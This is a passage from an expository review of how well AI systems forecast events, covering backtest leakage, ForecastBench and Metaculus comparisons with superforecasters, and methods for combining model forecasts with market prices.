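These studies all concern questions with settled answers. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) is closer to forecasting, because it trained a 3B and an 8B model to predict users' likes in Luxembourgish data, which nobody can do reliably. After supervised fine-tuning, both models were almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of prediction they were trained to make, with an ECE of 0.009 for the 3B model and 0.006 for the 8B model. The 3B model nearly matched the 8B model in calibration but not in accuracy. The 8B model's average confidence was 78% when it was right and 66% when it was wrong, which, given its calibration,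 implies an accuracy of about 75%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model without this tuning, reached 69%.

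## Live forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Most of the training studies tested their models on past events and relied on dates to keep the outcomes hidden from the model. In a live tournament, the model forecasts events that are still undecided, so no training text or web page can contain the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so researchers usually run backtests instead.

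### How backtests fail

In a backtest, the forecaster gets only information from before a past date and predicts events between then and the present. The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce the answer is "no", because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet.

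The same flaw affects published benchmarks. One was limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024 and included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved that early if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of that benchmark's questions had resolved early, and at least 10% of the questions in another benchmark were trivial for a similar reason. Questions written from news reports after the events have a related bias, because newspapers rarely report that something unremarkable did not happen. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate.

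Date limits on web searches are also unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize among pages from before October 2024, they found a page dated January that mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about American electoral politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

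A model's training data may include events after its stated knowledge cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This could have been a good guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, because the model's parameters normally stay fixed after release.

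Live questions solve these problems, but a model can still copy a human forecast it finds online or in its prompt, and it can also gamble. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gives each party a 50% chance of winning the next American presidential election and must answer many questions about politics in 2025. The forecaster could pick one party and answer every question as if its victory were certain. Under a proper scoring rule, this has a worse expected score than honest forecasts, but half the time it scores excellently. In a tournament with hundreds of entrants, such a gamble has a better chance of first place than careful forecasting.

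### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench is a live benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and INFER.

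In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

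"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it could rule out equal accuracy for each system. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so it could not rule out equal accuracy for any of them. The results were uncertain enough that a moderate advantage for either side was also possible.

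The humans and the AI systems did not answer the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. AI systems have answered as many as 3,076 market questions from later rounds.

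To compare the two groups, the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (f - o)^2 - (m - o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $m$ is the market price and $o$ is the outcome. If an event happens after a forecast of 80% and a price of 70%, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022.

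The leaderboard converts these averages to an index on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores about 50. The conversion adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, and that average keeps changing. The superforecasters' index therefore fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Comparing index values from different dates can give the false impression that one side has improved.

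### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the organisers compared systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Those forecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas research by the earlier Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. ForecastBench does use the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of a group, but not what the forecasters would learn from discussion.

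An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, collects further doubts from superforecasters. Every statistical step needed to compare results across two different sets of questions adds uncertainty. The organisers also test many AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

The adjustment for different questions is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't depend on the kind of question. Dominus found that it does depend on the market price, with entrants doing best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. However, correcting for the mix of prices in the human questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The correction doesn't account for changes in the markets themselves. If prices are more accurate now than in 2024, today's systems face a tougher comparison than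 the superforecasters did.

Good Judgment also raises doubts about whether market questions test judgment about unusual events. Its examples are questions where forecasts depend heavily on available statistics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its announcement that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity between AI and human forecasters better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results from it by early December.

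### Most entrants did worse than the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench gives models a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. A model that copies the price can look like a good forecaster without adding any information.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the supplied price would have an index of 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 scored no better than that. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

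The organisers also tested their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price it rose to 68.1, still below what they would have scored by repeating the price as their forecast. Most of a plain model's apparent skill on this part of the benchmark therefore came from the price in the prompt.

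In a stricter test, 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after correction for multiple comparisons. Dominus describes these entrants as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the benchmark's adjusted scores, which compare forecasts with the price on the due date. That price was ten days newer than the one shown and had a better Brier score (0.077 against 0.084). Entrants that couldn't look up current prices were therefore compared with a price that reflected information they didn't have.

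Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the newer price when each was tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that no correction is needed because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by topping the same leaderboard.

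### Metaculus: professionals against bots

Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid several of Good Judgment's objections. Its ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as bots (automated forecasting systems) during the same season. The professionals have three days per question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots submit theirs in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' answers.

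Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared ones could not help a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the outcome is "yes", the bot team's head-to-head score is

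$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professional team's probability}}$$

If the professionals gave the actual outcome 80% and the bots gave it 79%, the bots would score −1.26. The table adds the summer results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average into the probability that bots would give an outcome to which the professionals gave 80%:

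| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent to the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The professionals have always led, but neither 2026 lead is statistically significant. The 95% interval for spring was −4.9 to 2.4. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of about 6 points either way, so a modest lead for either team is possible. The change between the two seasons could also easily be due to chance. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer, because the interval for the second quarter of that year was entirely below −11.

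In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, though there were few questions of each type.

Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public, also suggest that bots are gaining on human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported that bots held five of the top ten places in August.

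Rankings in open contests can be misleading because many people answer only a few questions. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd in the spring Cup, ahead of about 97% of 1,130 people. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

### Plain models and assembled systems

These results are mostly for systems that combine one or more models with searches, repeated forecasts and later adjustments. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus also enters its own bots, all with the same simple design. Each bot searches for news, runs the same prompt of about 30 lines five times and submits a forecast that combines the five answers. The best of these finished second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but the best in spring 2026, which used GPT-5.1, finished only 18th of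 173.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that building a good system around a model adds about as much as nine months of model progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts plain models about six months behind specialised systems. Part of the gap in the spring tournament may have come from newer models, since other entrants could update their bots during the season. Among the bots whose makers answered a survey, nine of the ten best used GPT-5.4. The best simple bot still used GPT-5.1.

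Combining forecasts from more bots helps only up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than a team of the ten best.

The tournaments offer little evidence about fine-tuning, because entrants rarely isolate its effect. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, so its rank does not show how much the training helped.

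These rankings also don't measure calibration separately. Metaculus uses a log score and ForecastBench a Brier score, and both combine calibration with discrimination. The best indirect evidence of calibration comes from the bots' designs. According to Metaculus, most winners recalibrate their forecasts and set minimum and maximum probabilities, which limit the penalty for a confident error. But bot makers disagree about whether recalibration helps, and few of them run controlled tests.

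Good performance in tournaments may not extend to other kinds of question. Alexander reports that in a test about a year earlier by the Forecasting Research Institute, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Leading human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. It solved one within months. A single miss is weak evidence about calibration, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck.

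### Deferring to a market price

Since most entrants did worse than the market, an unsure model could submit the market price instead of its own forecast. This form of abstention still gives the user a probability, but it works only if a market exists and its prices are trustworthy. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. In that analysis, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

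The TimeSeek benchmark helps show when a model should defer. Lee and colleagues had ten models forecast 150 markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the price. These are the skill scores relative to the price for four of the models, with web search:

| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
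| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 5.9% | −13.6% | −16.5% | −82.9% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 11.8% | −2.2% | −31.1% | −57.9% | −94.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.5% | −9.5% | −34.4% | −59.5% | −96.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −13.2% | −40.1% | −95.5% | −101.8% | −133.4% |

Four of the ten models beat the market price just after opening, when few people may have traded, but none did halfway through or later. The very low skill scores near closing partly reflect how accurate the prices were by then. If the market's Brier score were 0.05, a model with a skill of −83% would have a Brier score of only 0.09.

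Web search improved every model's overall score but made the forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, GPT-5.2 scored −0.5% without search, almost matching the market, but −48.4% with it. These results support choosing whether to forecast, search or defer on each question. Lee and colleagues propose a system that would do this, but they did not build or test one.

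The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the gain from deferring to the market. Suppose Claude's forecast replaces the market price only when the price is between 30% and 70%, where Claude's skill was positive. If prices are well calibrated, the combination would have a Brier score about 10% better than the market's, while Claude's score alone was 6.8% worse. This estimate is optimistic because the rule was chosen after seeing the results. The study also gives no margins of error.

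TimeSeek is also a backtest. It relies on date-restricted search and uses markets that resolved soon after the latest cutoff stated for any of the models. Leaked outcomes would make the models look better than they are, so their poor performance late in a market is more convincing than their early advantage.

### How a weaker model can improve a stronger forecast

Deferring completely wastes anything the model knows that the market does not. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, study a mixture instead. If the external forecast is $g$ and the model's is $f$, the combined forecast is

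$$h = g + \lambda(f - g)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the system defers completely, and at $\lambda = 1$ it uses only the model. With $o$ as the outcome, the weight that gives the best expected Brier score, and the resulting improvement over $g$, are

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{M}{A}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{M^2}{A}$$

where $M$ is the average of $(f-g)(g-o)$ and $A$ is the average of $(f-g)^2$. $M$ is negative when the model tends to disagree with the external forecast in the right direction. The size of the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model is useful.

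The 100 negotiations show how a worse forecaster can improve a better one's forecasts. Suppose the external forecast is A's constant 60% (Brier score 0.24) and the model is the overconfident C (0.30). Then $M$ is −0.10 and $A$ is 0.26, so the best weight is about 0.38. The combined forecasts are 75% for the promising half and 37% for the doubtful half. Their Brier score is about 0.20, nearly as good as B's, because they still distinguish the two halves, as C's forecasts do, but without most of C's overconfidence.

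Tiwari and colleagues estimate the weights with what they call a competence gate. It uses only questions whose outcomes were known before the forecast date, and fits one set of weights for all questions and another for each source of external forecasts, such as Polymarket or a series of economic statistics. With $n$ resolved questions from a source, that source's own weights count for $n/(n+50)$ and the general ones for the rest, so the two count equally at 50 questions. With fewer than 150 resolved questions overall, the gate returns the external forecast. A final step recalibrates the result.

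The researchers tested the gate on 4,974 past questions with four open models, the largest of which was gpt-oss-120b. The models had no web search and did not see the external forecast. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the recalibrated external forecast's 0.0757. The gate scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the external forecast (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). Using one set of weights for all sources improved the score by 1.9%, so learning separate weights accounted for a little under half of the gain.

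The gain varied by source. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores:

| Source of the external forecast | Questions | External Brier score | With the gate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| US economic statistics | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
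| Share prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

For economic statistics and share prices, the external forecast came from statistical models. On Polymarket, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

The models also contributed less when more people had taken part. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the lowest participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. If a market gave an interest rate cut a 70% chance and all the models gave it 55%, the combined forecast before recalibration would be 67% with a weight of 0.20 and 69.6% with a weight of 0.03. Perhaps a large crowd has already used most of the information reflected in the models' forecasts.

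Including the external forecast in the models' prompts cut the benefit of combining it with the models' forecasts by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 in Brier score. This is an argument against putting the price in the prompt, as ForecastBench does, at least when the purpose is to measure what a model can add. A model given the price tends to repeat information the system already has.

The gate still needs a convincing test on new questions. On 1,173 held-out questions from late February 2026 onward, it improved the Brier score by 0.0023, close to the 0.0025 in the main test. But the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the gain may be due to chance. Both tests were backtests, so the models may have already learned some of the outcomes.

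### Why stated confidence is a poor guide to deferring

A simpler system might use the model's forecast when the model says it is confident and the market price otherwise. Tiwari and colleagues found that stated confidence was no better than guessing at identifying the questions on which a model would beat the external forecast (AUROC 0.46 to 0.50). Signals based on how the model and the external source had compared on earlier questions reached an AUROC of 0.68.

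A likely reason is that the model's confidence concerns only its own forecast, while beating the market depends on both forecasts. If a model confidently gives an event 95% and the market gives it 98%, the market scores better when the event happens. If the model gives another event an uncertain 55% and the market gives it 30%, the model scores better when that event happens. Even a perfectly calibrated model could not distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on a market price it has not seen.
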